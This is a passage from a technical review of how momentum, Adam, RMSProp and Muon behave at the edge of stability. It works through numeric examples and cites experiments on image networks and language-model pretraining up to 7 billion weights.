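The weights climb for six iterations and cover about 24 plain step-lengths before they turn. Plain gradient descent would turn back at once.

Momentum can also raise the loss on a simple quadratic. Suppose the loss is 5x², with η = 0.01 and β = 0.9. The curvature is 10, far below the stability threshold of 200 for plain gradient descent, which approaches the minimum from one side when started at x = 1. With momentum, x reaches about −0.03 after five steps and continues to −0.60 by the ninth. The loss falls from 5 to 0.004, then rises to 1.8.

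Goh compares this motion to a weight on a spring with friction. Gradient descent with momentum overshoots whenever the curvature exceeds (1 − √β)²/η, which is only 0.26 in this case. Plain gradient descent overshoots above 1/η, or 100. With momentum, steady descent can therefore fail at curvatures far below those that make training unstable.

### Which barriers momentum can pass

Goh repeats a popular picture of momentum as a heavy ball that rolls through "small humps and local minima", and calls it right but incomplete. The size of the humps the ball can cross follows from the coasting example.

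With a slope of 1 and η = 0.01, a plain step covers 0.01. At full speed, the weights can coast up a rise of about 0.24. If the uphill slope is twice as steep, they stop after three iterations but reach a similar height of 0.26. They need a much longer descent to pick up that speed, since reaching 90% of it takes 22 iterations and a fall of about 1.4. The height they can climb is also proportional to η and to the square of the downhill slope, so if both slopes are ten times gentler, the weights climb only a hundredth as high.

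Momentum can thus carry training out of a shallow dip that would trap plain gradient descent at the same η. It can also carry training past a very thin ridge, because at full speed each iteration covers ten times the distance of a plain gradient step, and the ridge may fall between two visited points. But momentum does not help with a wide barrier that takes hundreds of steps to climb, because the speed from before the barrier runs out during the climb.

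There is also a limit on height, which follows from the inequality behind the descent lemma. Let dₜ = wₜ − wₜ₋₁ be the latest movement, and define an energy

Eₜ = L(wₜ) + (β/2η)‖dₜ‖²

The second term plays the part of a ball's energy of motion. The update makes dₜ₊₁ equal to βdₜ − η∇L(wₜ). If the curvature along the step is at most M, substituting this into the inequality gives

Eₜ₊₁ ≤ Eₜ − ((1 − β)/η − M/2)‖dₜ₊₁‖²

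So if M never exceeds 2(1 − β)/η, the energy never rises. A run that starts at rest has E₀ = L(w₀), so its loss can never exceed its starting loss. The same calculation shows that this bound also holds at the points between steps. Under this condition, a run with momentum can cross a ridge higher than its current loss, but not one higher than its starting loss.

Bouncing between the walls of a straight valley does not build up speed along it, even with momentum. If the gradients across the valley alternate in sign with constant size g, the speed across it is only g/(1 + β), about half of g when β is 0.9.

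### Full-batch thresholds

This cancellation raises the stability threshold. At the threshold, the weight on a quadratic of curvature a jumps from x to −x and back forever. The gradient alternates between ax and −ax, so each movement has length ηax/(1 + β). That length must equal 2x, which gives

a = (2 + 2β)/η

Nesterov momentum is a variant that measures the gradient at a look-ahead point, wₜ − ηβvₜ, instead of at wₜ. In the same back-and-forth motion, the look-ahead point is 1 + 2β times as far from the minimum as the weight is. The larger gradient there lowers the threshold to

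a = (2 + 2β)/(η(1 + 2β))

Cohen and colleagues prove that gradient descent with momentum diverges on a quadratic whose sharpness is above a threshold. With η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, this threshold is 380 for Polyak momentum and about 136 for Nesterov momentum, compared with 200 for plain gradient descent.

They then checked whether real networks reach these thresholds. They trained their main CIFAR-10 network by full-batch gradient descent with η = 0.01 and several values of β. With both kinds of momentum, the sharpness rose to the predicted threshold and levelled off. They repeated the test at β = 0.9 on fully connected and convolutional networks, with tanh and ReLU units and with squared error and cross-entropy losses. There, the sharpness either settled just above the threshold or oscillated around it, sometimes quickly and sometimes slowly.

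At the full-batch edge of stability, the sharpness is therefore far above 2(1 − β)/η, which is 20 in this example. The energy argument does not apply there, so it does not rule out crossing higher barriers. These experiments did not test for such crossings.

### Small batches reverse the effect

With full batches, Polyak momentum lets training enter sharper regions. With small batches, it keeps training in flatter ones. In *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues tracked batch sharpness, the average curvature of a mini-batch's loss along its own gradient. It rose and then levelled off, as it does under plain SGD, but the level depended on the batch size. For η = 0.01 and β = 0.9, the levels they identify are:

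| Optimizer | Small batches | Large batches |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 2/η = 200 | 2/η = 200 |
| Polyak momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 20 | 2(1 + β)/η = 380 |
| Nesterov momentum | 2(1 − β)/η = 20 | 2(1 + β)/(η(1 + 2β)) ≈ 136 |

On 8,000 CIFAR-10 images, batches of up to 16 counted as small. Between small and large batches, the level rose gradually with batch size, and much practical CIFAR-10 training falls in this intermediate range. Nesterov momentum reached its large-batch level at smaller batches than Polyak momentum did. The ordinary sharpness also stayed low with small batches, ending at about 13 in one run with these settings and batches of 16.

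The effect reverses because momentum weakens pushes that alternate in sign and strengthens pushes that do not. In full-batch training, the unstable oscillation changes sign at every step, so successive gradients partly cancel. With small batches, the curvature varies randomly from batch to batch, so the resulting pushes don't alternate regularly. Each push stays in the velocity and acts again, more weakly, on later steps, moving the weights 1/(1 − β) times as far in total as a plain step would. The noise therefore acts as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β), and the small-batch level is 2 divided by that rate.

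For a single weight, Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues derive a formula that contains both effects. If the batch curvature has mean a and variance σ², the average squared error shrinks only when η is below η_max, where

1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + σ²/(2a(1 − β))

Momentum makes the first term smaller and the second one larger. Take the model with two training examples whose curvatures are 30 and 10, so that a = 20 and σ² = 100 with one example per batch:

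| Training | η_max without momentum | η_max with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Full batch | 0.100 | 0.190 |
| One example per batch | 0.080 | 0.033 |

Momentum nearly doubles the largest stable learning rate in the first case and more than halves it in the second.

Changing the settings partway through a small-batch run had the same effects as under plain SGD. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 also caused a catapult, and lowering β let the batch sharpness rise again. These tests matter because the theory is incomplete. It shows that, for models with many weights, small-batch momentum becomes unstable under approximately the same condition as plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β). But nobody has proved directly that batch sharpness controls stability under momentum, especially at larger batch sizes. The experiments are also limited to fairly small models, up to ResNet-18, and mostly to image classification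 with squared error.

### Larger catapults

Momentum also changes what happens after training crosses a stability threshold. *Gradient Descent with Polyak's Momentum Finds Flatter Minima via Large Catapults* (Phunyaphibarn, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared full-batch gradient descent with and without momentum while gradually raising the learning rate.

Their simplest network had the output Σ(uᵢ² − vᵢ²)xᵢ. They trained it on 50 examples with 100 inputs each, and only five of the inputs affected the target. Without momentum, the sharpness fell in a series of small drops, each with a loss spike, and ended just below the final threshold. With β = 0.9, a single catapult took the sharpness far below the threshold. In the runs where this happened, the test loss fell nearly to zero.

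They found larger drops with momentum in fully connected ReLU networks too, trained on 1,000 and 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. Momentum has a higher stability threshold at the same learning rate, so they multiplied the learning rate by 1 + β in these momentum runs to make the thresholds equal. A difference in threshold therefore can't explain the larger drops.

Phunyaphibarn and colleagues propose that momentum prolongs self-stabilization. The push towards lower sharpness points the same way on both sides of the valley, so it builds up in the velocity, while the oscillation partly cancels. Once the sharpness is below the threshold, the accumulated velocity still carries the weights towards flatter regions. Momentum also makes the oscillation die out more slowly, so the push lasts longer.

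They tested the two parts of this explanation on the loss ½u²v², for positive u. Its minima lie along v = 0, where the sharpness is u². They started just above the threshold and switched optimizers when the sharpness fell below it. Momentum only before the switch reduced sharpness more than plain gradient descent did. Momentum only after it reduced sharpness further still, and momentum throughout reduced it most, by about 3.9 times the drop without momentum. The drops were small, roughly from 100 to 99 without momentum and to 96 with it throughout, because the run started so close to the threshold. The four methods ranked in the same order on the network with 100 inputs.

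In the two-weight example, as in the two-layer linear network, no barrier separates the starting point from the flatter minima. Phunyaphibarn and colleagues did not test for barriers in the larger networks. They found that the flatter minima did not always give better test results.

### When momentum makes little difference

At small learning rates, most of these differences disappear. Wang, Malladi and colleagues prove in *The Marginal Value of Momentum for Small Learning Rate SGD* (2023) that SGD with momentum then behaves much like plain SGD with learning rate η/(1 − β). Over a number of steps inversely proportional to that rate, the two methods produce nearly the same distribution of results. Over much longer runs, they also drift in the same way along a continuous set of minima.

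Each gradient moves the weights by the same total amount in both methods, but momentum spreads the movement over a few dozen steps. If the learning rate is small enough, the landscape around the weights hardly changes during those steps. The coasting distance shrinks along with η, so when η is small enough, momentum can't carry the weights over a barrier of fixed width. The matched version of plain SGD is a useful comparison even at larger rates. When β is 0.9, one matched step is as long as ten plain steps, so a coast of 24 plain step-lengths is only 2.4 matched steps.

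This result also counts against a common explanation of why momentum works, which is that it averages away mini-batch noise. Wang and colleagues give the example of a constant slope plus random noise. At β = 0.9, with matched learning rates, a single momentum step has one nineteenth the variance of a plain SGD step. But successive momentum steps share most of their noise, so their errors add up instead of cancelling. After many steps, the weights are about as widely scattered as under plain SGD, although the path looks much smoother.

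Their experiments suggest that many practical learning rates are small enough for the result to apply. When they trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a large image-classification dataset, momentum made little difference to performance with batches of 1,024 but clearly helped with much larger batches, where the best learning rate is higher. They also fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model, on five text-classification tasks. The average scores with and without momentum differed by at most 0.7 percentage points.

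A further experiment tested whether curvature explains momentum's advantage at large learning rates. With batches of 512 on CIFAR-10, momentum gave a ResNet-32 better test accuracy than plain SGD at the matched learning rate. To reduce only the effect of curvature, Wang and colleagues then lowered the learning rate, took proportionally more steps, and amplified the noise to keep its total effect the same. The gap shrank until momentum had no evident advantage, so its benefit in this case came mainly from handling curvature.

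The theorem does not cover training at the edge of stochastic stability, because the learning rate there is not small relative to the curvature. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues compared momentum at η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 with plain SGD at η = 0.01, using batches of four. Batch sharpness settled near 200 in both runs, and ordinary sharpness also levelled off at similar values. But the two sets of weights were about as far from each other as each was from its starting point, and the networks gave noticeably different outputs on test images. There was no second run of plain SGD for comparison, so some of this separation may be due to chance rather than momentum. The two methods could also still produce similar results on average over many runs.

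## RMSProp, Adam and Muon: rescaled steps

Plain gradient descent uses one learning rate for every weight, so the sharpest direction limits progress in all the others. RMSProp and Adam give each weight its own step size, based on the recent size of its gradient. They also train at an edge of stability, but unlike gradient descent's edge, it doesn't keep them out of sharp regions. Muon rescales the step for each weight matrix as a whole. It has its own edge of stability, where some events that coincide in gradient descent happen separately.

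### Preconditioning

RMSProp keeps a running average ν of each weight's squared gradient. If g is the current gradient, the update is

νₜ₊₁ = β₂νₜ + (1 − β₂)g²

wₜ₊₁ = wₜ − ηg/√νₜ₊₁

where the squaring, the square root and the division apply to each weight separately. The number β₂ is typically between 0.9 and 0.999, and a larger value makes ν change more slowly. Adam adds momentum by replacing g in the second line with a running average of gradients:

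mₜ₊₁ = β₁mₜ + (1 − β₁)g

Both methods usually add a tiny constant to √ν so that they never divide by zero.

Rescaling a gradient this way is called preconditioning, and the matrix P that holds the divisors is the preconditioner. The earlier quadratic has curvatures 20 and 1, so its gradient is (20x, y). Suppose recent gradients had a typical size of 10 in x and 1 in y. Dividing by these sizes gives (2x, y), so training behaves as if the curvatures were 2 and 1. The largest stable learning rate rises from 0.1 to 1. At η = 0.6, each step multiplies the two errors by −0.2 and 0.4, whereas plain gradient descent at η = 0.09 multiplied them by −0.8 and 0.91.

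The preconditioned sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of P^(−1/2)HP^(−1/2), where H is the Hessian. In the example it is 2. If P stays fixed, the earlier stability thresholds still hold, with preconditioned sharpness in place of sharpness. Adam multiplies each new gradient by 1 − β₁, which makes it equivalent to Polyak momentum with learning rate η(1 − β₁). Its threshold is therefore

(2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

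or 38/η at the usual β₁ = 0.9.

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, lowers the threshold a little. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues, 2026) shows that a decay of strength γ replaces 2/η with 2/η − γ. With η = 0.001 and γ = 0.1, the threshold drops from 38,000 to about 37,998.

### The adaptive edge of stability

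In real training P changes at every step, so the threshold for a fixed P might not apply. Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues tested this (*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability*, 2022). They trained a network with full-batch Adam, saved ν from the middle of the run, and then trained the same architecture from scratch with ν fixed at the saved values. The preconditioned sharpness rose to 38/η and levelled off, as expected.

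They then let ν change as usual. The main network had five hidden layers of 200 tanh units and trained on all of CIFAR-10. Whether they varied η, β₁ or β₂, the preconditioned sharpness settled near the value given by the same formula. It did so even at β₂ = 0.9, where ν changes quickly and a fixed P should be a poor approximation. They found the same pattern in a convolutional network and two Wide ResNets, and with eight adaptive optimizers, each at its own threshold. They call this regime the adaptive edge of stability.

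When Cohen and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet with mini-batches, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the full-batch threshold. It almost reached the threshold at the largest batch size and stayed lower at smaller ones, much as ordinary sharpness does under SGD.

The one consistent exception was full-batch Adam at extremely small learning rates, where the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the threshold. It rose to the threshold as soon as they froze ν in the middle of a run, so the changes in ν must have been keeping it below. They suspect that momentum produces large gradients even when training is stable, and that these gradients keep raising ν.

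### Advancing into sharper regions

Once training reached the edge, the raw sharpness (measured without rescaling) kept rising with real Adam but mostly stopped rising with ν frozen. To see why, Cohen and colleagues examined 200 steps of an Adam run with a small learning rate. When the preconditioned sharpness passed the threshold, the weights began to oscillate and the gradients grew. Larger gradients raised ν, which shortened the steps and brought the preconditioned sharpness back down. The gradients then shrank and the cycle began again, but the raw sharpness had continued to grow.

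For example, suppose RMSProp is minimizing ½ax², where x is a single weight. Its effective step size, the number that multiplies the gradient, is η/√ν. While this is below 2/a, x shrinks, so the gradient and ν shrink too and the effective step size grows. Once it exceeds 2/a, x grows and the effective step size shrinks. Eventually x jumps back and forth between η/2 and −η/2, where the gradient has size aη/2 and the effective step size is exactly 2/a, so doubling a halves the effective step size.

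In the earlier valley with loss ½yx² + 2(30 − y), oscillations in x kept gradient descent with η = 0.1 from staying at a sharpness above 20. RMSProp with η = 0.01 eventually oscillates between about x = −0.005 and x = 0.005. These oscillations contribute only about 0.00001 to the gradient in y, against a slope of 2 along the floor in the opposite direction, so y keeps rising by about 0.01 per step however sharp the valley becomes.

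This push grows with the square of η, so large learning rates should favour flatter regions, and in experiments they did. At a larger learning rate, Adam's instabilities ended with a drop in both raw and preconditioned sharpness, much like the catapult effect. When Cohen and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 to a fixed training loss, smaller values of η led to sharper solutions. So did smaller values of β₂, perhaps because ν then adapts quickly enough to end an instability before the weights move to a flatter region. The sharper solutions also had higher test error, but the experiment does not show that sharpness caused it.

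When Adam and gradient descent with momentum took a similar number of steps, Adam's solution was generally much sharper. But momentum with a small η can find sharper solutions than Adam with a large η.

For plain gradient descent, the learning rate alone determines which weights are too sharp to stay near. With an adaptive method, whether the same weights are stable also depends on ν, and therefore on the gradients seen during training. The edge of stability therefore confines Adam much less than it confines gradient descent.

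### The central flow of RMSProp

In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues averaged out RMSProp's oscillations as they had done for gradient descent. They began with a scalar version, which divides the whole gradient by one number based on the gradient's average squared length. At the edge of stability, this version's effective step size averages 2/S, where S is the current sharpness, which is the largest stable step size at the current weights. The optimizer never computes a second derivative, but its oscillations make the gradients larger where the curvature is high, and larger gradients reduce the effective step size.

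For ordinary RMSProp, each weight has its own effective step size sᵢ. Cohen and colleagues show that, once ν has caught up with the current weights, these step sizes minimize

Σ 1/sᵢ + (1/η²) Σ sᵢgᵢ²

among all choices that keep training locally stable, where g is the gradient along the averaged path. The first sum favours large steps. The second favours small steps where the gradient is large, which slows training, but it matters less as η grows. In their tests, these step sizes usually reduced the loss faster than plain gradient descent at its largest stable learning rate, though not always. Step sizes chosen using only the first sum did better still.

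Oscillation also pushes the weights towards lower curvature, as it does in gradient descent. Longer steps are stable where curvature is lower, so this push can speed up training later. In the scalar version, η affects the averaged path at the edge of stability only through this push. A larger η strengthens the push, which often slows progress at first but allows longer steps afterwards.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether this steering matters by simulating the central flows without the push towards lower curvature. For the scalar version, they used Mamba, a sequence model, on a sorting task. Without the push, the loss fell faster at first, but the weights moved into sharper regions, where the steps had to be smaller, and training was slower in the long run. The result was similar for ordinary RMSProp on a ResNet. The flow without the push followed a sharper path, took smaller steps and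 reduced the loss more slowly. So choosing the largest stable step at each point does not fully explain how well these optimizers work.

These experiments used small networks, full batches and no momentum, so they do not cover Adam itself. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) develops a smooth model of Adam with momentum. It suggests Adam may be so forgiving because momentum raises the stability threshold while preconditioning lets the raw sharpness keep rising.

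The central flow of RMSProp is also weaker evidence about barriers than that of gradient descent. The loss always falls along gradient descent's central flow, but Cohen and colleagues point out that the scalar RMSProp flow is not a gradient flow and does not immediately provide a quantity that always falls.

The averaged weights can move uphill. With β₂ = 0, scalar RMSProp takes steps of fixed length η. If it starts at x = 3 and y = 20 in the same valley, with η = 6, it jumps back and forth between about 3 and −3 in x, while y falls to about 17.3 in ten steps. The loss on the valley floor rises from 20 to about 25. The total loss still falls, from 110 to about 103, because the valley widens as y falls and the jumps then add less loss. This learning rate is unrealistically large, and the example has no barrier, but it shows that the argument for gradient descent does not automatically carry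 over.

### Muon and generalized sharpness

Muon works on each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix gradient can be written as G = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain perpendicular directions and Σ contains the singular values, which measure the gradient's strength along those directions. Muon sets all the singular values to about 1 and moves along UVᵀ. For example, a diagonal gradient with entries 10 and 0.1 becomes one with both entries about 1. Muon usually does this to a running sum of gradients, as in momentum.

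Islamov, Crawshaw and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Operates at the Edge of Stability*, define an edge of stability for a family of methods that includes Muon without momentum. The methods differ in how they measure the length of a step. Gradient descent uses ordinary distance. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each weight's gradient, measures a step by the largest change in any single weight. Spectral descent, the basis of Muon, uses the largest singular value of the change in any layer. The generalized sharpness is then

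S = max dᵀHd

over all steps d of length 1. It can be much larger than the ordinary sharpness. If 1,000 weights each have curvature 1 and do not interact, the ordinary sharpness is 1. But a step that changes every weight by 1 also has length 1 for sign descent, so the generalized sharpness is 1,000.

The threshold is again 2/η. For methods such as Muon, whose steps do not shrink with the gradient, one first divides S by a suitable measure of the gradient's size. Islamov and colleagues trained fully connected and convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a transformer on Shakespeare's text, with full batches and no momentum. The generalized sharpness rose to 2/η and stayed at or slightly above it. For sign-based and spectral methods on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, the ordinary sharpness stayed well below 2/η. The generalized sharpness values are estimates, because the exact maximum is too hard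 to find for these norms, and a search from several random starting points can miss it.

They also found that sign-based and spectral descent have a stage that gradient descent lacks. The weights began to oscillate before the generalized sharpness reached 2/η, although training on the local quadratic approximation would not yet have diverged.

The threshold also predicts divergence less reliably here. On a quadratic, Islamov and colleagues prove convergence from every starting point when S is below 2/η. Above 2/η, they prove divergence only from points on a particular line and leave open whether it happens from almost everywhere. Zaika and Shumaylov (2026), in *Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent Has Many Edges of Stability*, show that some quadratics have regions of starting points from which the method still converges above the threshold, unless the measure of length comes from an inner product,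 as in ordinary or preconditioned gradient descent. In one example with two weights, the first threshold is η = 4/3, but the method still converges from about a third of starting directions at learning rates between 4/3 and 2. Their proofs require a smooth measure of length, so they do not strictly cover Muon's.

The same analysis gives a different result for Muon than for Adam. In *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Čović, Lipshitz and colleagues (2026) worked out the preconditioner implied by each Muon step and measured the preconditioned sharpness. They trained a small network on part of CIFAR-10 with full batches and momentum of 0.9. The preconditioned sharpness rose above the stability threshold for momentum, but training did not diverge.

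This doesn't contradict the results on generalized sharpness, since it uses a different measure and includes momentum. The threshold for Adam assumes that the preconditioner changes slowly, but Muon's can change completely from one step to the next. For a single weight, Muon without momentum is sign descent. With η = 0.1, a weight can alternate forever between 0.01 and −0.09 on the loss ½ax². Its preconditioned sharpness then alternates between 100 and about 11, while the threshold is 20. Čović and colleagues suggest another reason, that Muon's updates are poorly aligned with the sharpest directions. That would fit a comparison by Wang and others, summarized in *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), which found that Muon and Adam steps have similar first-order decreases in the loss, but that curvature offsets less of the decrease for Muon. The exact stability boundary of Muon with momentum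 is still unknown.

### Muon in language models

When gradient descent runs on a one-weight quadratic with curvature 2/η, each step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and training is on the border between convergence and divergence. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, examined whether these three conditions still coincide when language models with 22 million to 1 billion weights are trained with Muon. Nearly all their experiments used Muon without momentum, and they used AdamW (Adam with weight decay) for the weights that Muon does not handle.

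They give a small example in which the loss and the direction of the updates come apart. Let the loss be half the sum of the squared entries of a 3 × 3 matrix, so that the gradient equals the matrix itself. With η = 1, a Muon step subtracts 1 from each positive diagonal entry:

| Diagonal entries before the step | After the step | Change in loss | Cosine between this update and the next |
|---|---|---|---|
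| 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.9 | −1 |
| 0.1, 1.1, 1.2 | −0.9, 0.1, 0.2 | −0.9 | 1/3 |

Both rows have the same curvature, learning rate and change in loss, but the next update completely reverses the first one in the top row and points in mostly the same direction as the first one in the bottom row.

For the language models, Chen and colleagues measured the curvature along the steps Muon takes. When this curvature equals 2ρ/η, a step leaves the loss unchanged on average, which they call loss balance. Here ρ is the fraction of the largest possible first-order decrease in the loss that a mini-batch update achieves. It is 1 with full batches and lower with small batches, because their updates are noisier.

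They trained a model with 130 million weights on 5.2 billion tokens of web text at four learning rates. In every run, the curvature along the steps rose to about 2ρ/η early on and stayed close to it. The generalized sharpness was much larger and approached 2/η later, while the learning rate was constant. So the generalized sharpness still saturates as it does in small networks, but the loss no longer falls at every step even before that happens. An average Muon step then hardly changed the loss, but the model continued to improve over longer periods.

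Successive updates were far from reversing each other. The median cosine between them was −0.03 to −0.05, compared with −1 for exact reversal. The models with a billion weights also stayed near loss balance and had slightly negative cosines, though Chen and colleagues did not measure their generalized sharpness. In smaller networks, larger batches brought the cosine closer to −1.

Random directions in a space with millions of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so mini-batch noise could explain cosines close to zero. To test this, Chen and colleagues froze a small transformer at several points in training and computed updates from independent batches. The average cosine between these updates was slightly positive. Between consecutive steps of real training at a constant learning rate, the average was about −0.03, and the cosine was negative for more than 99% of pairs. Noise therefore explains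 much of why the updates are nearly perpendicular, but the tendency of each update to point slightly against the previous one must come from the movement of the weights between steps.

In one run of the 130-million-weight model with momentum of 0.95, the median cosine between successive updates was +0.71, while the curvature along the steps still stayed near loss balance. Ordinary Muon training uses momentum, so we should not expect it to show the negative cosines seen without momentum.

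Chen and colleagues also doubled Muon's learning rate from 0.04 to 0.08 partway through training the two smaller models. At first, this made the average Muon step raise the loss. The 130-million-weight model returned to loss balance after 1,000 more steps. By the end of training, after the usual learning-rate decay, both models had a lower validation loss than the runs that stayed at 0.04. So a learning rate that raises the loss at first can still be the better choice. But the researchers did not measure the loss between the two endpoints, so the experiment does not show whether the faster run passed a barrier or made more progress along the same valley.

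## Language-model pretraining: measurements up to 7 billion parameters

In pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Three studies from 2026 looked for the edge of stability during pretraining and found it in many models with up to 787 million weights, mostly while the learning rate was high. For a model with 7 billion weights, the evidence shows only that the sharpness rose. The studies disagree about small batches, where one found no edge and another found an edge caused by noise.

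### Critical sharpness

Researchers usually measure sharpness by repeatedly multiplying the Hessian by a vector. This is slow for a large language model, and it requires second derivatives, which the fast attention code used to train such models often does not support. Kalra and colleagues use a measure that takes less compute and requires only the loss.

Let d be the optimizer's update direction. The critical learning rate η_c is the smallest learning rate at which a single step along d would raise the loss, and the critical sharpness is 2/η_c. The search for η_c doubles or halves a trial learning rate until the loss at the trial point crosses the current loss, then narrows down the crossing by bisection. It usually takes five or six evaluations of the loss.

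For gradient descent on a quadratic, critical sharpness is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the squared gradient component in each eigenvector's direction. It can therefore be much lower than the sharpness. In the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1, suppose the error is 0.01 in the sharp direction and 1 in the flat one. The gradient is (0.2, 1), so the critical sharpness is (0.04 × 20 + 1 × 1)/1.04, or about 1.7. A single step lowers the loss at any learning rate up to about 1.16, although gradient descent eventually diverges at any rate above 0.1.

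The two measures converge once training oscillates, because the gradient then points mostly in the sharp directions. When Kalra and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with full batches, the ordinary sharpness rose gradually, while the critical sharpness hardly changed at first and then jumped to 2/η.

The next experiments used transformers with about 100 million weights, trained on 10 billion tokens of web text with AdamW and about a million tokens per step. The learning rate rose during a warmup, stayed constant for a long phase, then decayed. The preconditioned sharpness fell during the warmup, stayed at Adam's stability threshold during the constant phase and rose during the decay. Critical sharpness followed the same pattern but stayed somewhat below the threshold. These small language models therefore trained at the edge of stability while the learning rate was constant.

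### Rising sharpness in OLMo-2 7B

OLMo-2 7B is a language model with 7 billion weights. Its developers released checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Kalra and colleagues measured critical sharpness at checkpoints from pretraining, which used 4 trillion tokens, and from mid-training, a later stage that used 50 billion. Critical sharpness fell quickly at the start and then kept rising through the rest of both stages. This is the first evidence of progressive sharpening in a language model of this size.

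The rise in sharpness does not show that the run was at the edge of stability, because the learning rate fell for nearly the whole run. The schedule would have lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak after 5 trillion tokens. Pretraining stopped at 4 trillion, when the rate was about 19% of its peak, so the stability threshold had risen more than fivefold. Sharpness would rise if training stayed at this moving threshold, but it could also rise while remaining well below it.

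Comparing the sharpness with the threshold would settle the question, but two approximations make that comparison unreliable. Kalra and colleagues used batches about 60 times smaller than the original ones, which changes the threshold. They also lacked the optimizer's saved state, so they rebuilt Adam's running averages over 100 steps with the weights held fixed, then measured over the next 100. The measurements are good enough to detect a trend, but not to determine where the run was relative to its own threshold.

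### Testing a slightly larger learning rate

In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether training was at the edge of stability at more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs of GPT-style models. The models had 43 million to 787 million weights and were trained with AdamW.

At each checkpoint, Cai and colleagues froze Adam's preconditioner and replaced the loss on every mini-batch with its quadratic approximation. They then simulated 50 training steps on these quadratics, or 25 for the larger models, at several learning rates around the real one, using the same batches each time. The critical factor q is the smallest multiple of the real learning rate at which the simulation diverges. They count a checkpoint as at the edge if q is between 0.9 and 1.1.

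Negative curvature complicates this test. In a direction where the curvature is −c, a gradient step multiplies the displacement by 1 + ηc, so the quadratic diverges at every learning rate. Cai and colleagues found such directions throughout pretraining. They estimated the most negative curvature at each checkpoint and added a penalty just large enough to cancel it. At one checkpoint, the simulations showed no clear stability boundary without the penalty. A boundary appeared when they added the estimated penalty of about 408, and it remained when they raised the penalty to 600.

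After warmup, the most negative curvature was usually less than a tenth of the size of the most positive one. Even that much matters over many steps. If the most positive curvature is 2/η and the most negative is a tenth of that size, plain gradient descent on the local quadratic approximation multiplies a displacement along the most negative direction by 1.2 at each step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps. Real training did not diverge like this. Cai and colleagues call this regime the edge of convexity because the loss is almost but not quite convex near the weights.

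A point with negative curvature cannot be a local minimum, so these runs were not at the bottom of small pits that they could leave only by jumping. They could still have been inside a larger basin.

Three of the four model sizes were trained at the same eight peak learning rates, with ten checkpoints per run from the constant phase. At the three lowest rates, 54 of the 90 checkpoints were at the edge, and 79 had slight negative curvature as defined above. At peak rates of 0.01 and higher, only 12 of 90 were at the edge. Most of the others were beyond it, so the quadratic diverged at the learning rate used in training, while the training run itself continued. The highest rates also gave a worse final loss.

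A run can exceed the estimated edge of stability and still be well tuned. The best peak learning rate for the 787-million-weight model was 0.0025. At that rate and the four higher ones, the actual learning rate clearly exceeded the estimated critical rate at 44 of 50 checkpoints. Only six checkpoints did not clearly exceed it, so at least four of the ten at 0.0025 must have.

### When the edge disappears

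Cai and colleagues found that the edge was absent under two conditions, one of which was a small batch size. They trained the 43-million-weight model with batches of 256, 512 and 1,024 sequences, adjusting the learning rate to match. q stayed close to 1 for most of training with the two larger sizes, but only at the first few checkpoints with batches of 256. From step 3,600 on, none of the learning rates they tried made the simulation diverge.

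The batch size at which the edge appeared varied across five text datasets. It had a correlation of 0.95 with the largest batch size that still gave a near-optimal final loss.

The other condition was a large enough drop in the learning rate. In three runs with a peak rate of 0.002, eight of the nine checkpoints before the drop were at the edge. Cai and colleagues then cut the rate to 60%, 45% or 30% of its peak, and none of the later checkpoints was at the edge. After the cut to 60%, the median q was 1.3. If the curvature had not changed, q would have been about 1.7, so the curvature probably rose after the cut, but not enough to bring training back to the edge.

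Some other runs did return to the edge. After the learning rate was cut to 70%, 26 of 36 later checkpoints were at the edge when the peak learning rate was 0.008, seven when it was 0.004 and none when it was 0.0005.

### How long a quadratic stays accurate

Cai and colleagues' simulations show that local quadratics often fail at a learning rate slightly higher than the one used in training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) asked how well local quadratics work at the learning rate used. They trained a transformer with 150 million weights on 3 billion tokens, using Adam and batches of 1, 64 or 1,024 sequences. The learning rate decayed to a tenth of its peak.

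They saved a checkpoint after every tenth of training. From each one, they trained for another tenth of the token budget on a simplified problem, keeping the optimizer's state and learning-rate schedule. The milder of two simplifications replaces the network with its linear approximation at the checkpoint but keeps the cross-entropy loss. The stronger one also replaces the loss with a quadratic. Both problems are convex, because making the network linear removes the part of the Hessian that can be negative.

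Meterez and colleagues then evaluated the resulting weights on the real network and compared the drop in loss with the drop in the original run. The table gives the percentage of the total token budget over which the two drops agreed to within 10%. The highest possible value is 10% of the budget, because each test covered a tenth of training.

| Batch size | Simplified problem | From 10% of training | From 50% | From 70% | From 80% | From 90% |
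|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Linear network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| 64 | Linear network | 0.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 7.1 | 10.0 |
| 64 | Quadratic loss | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 8.4 |
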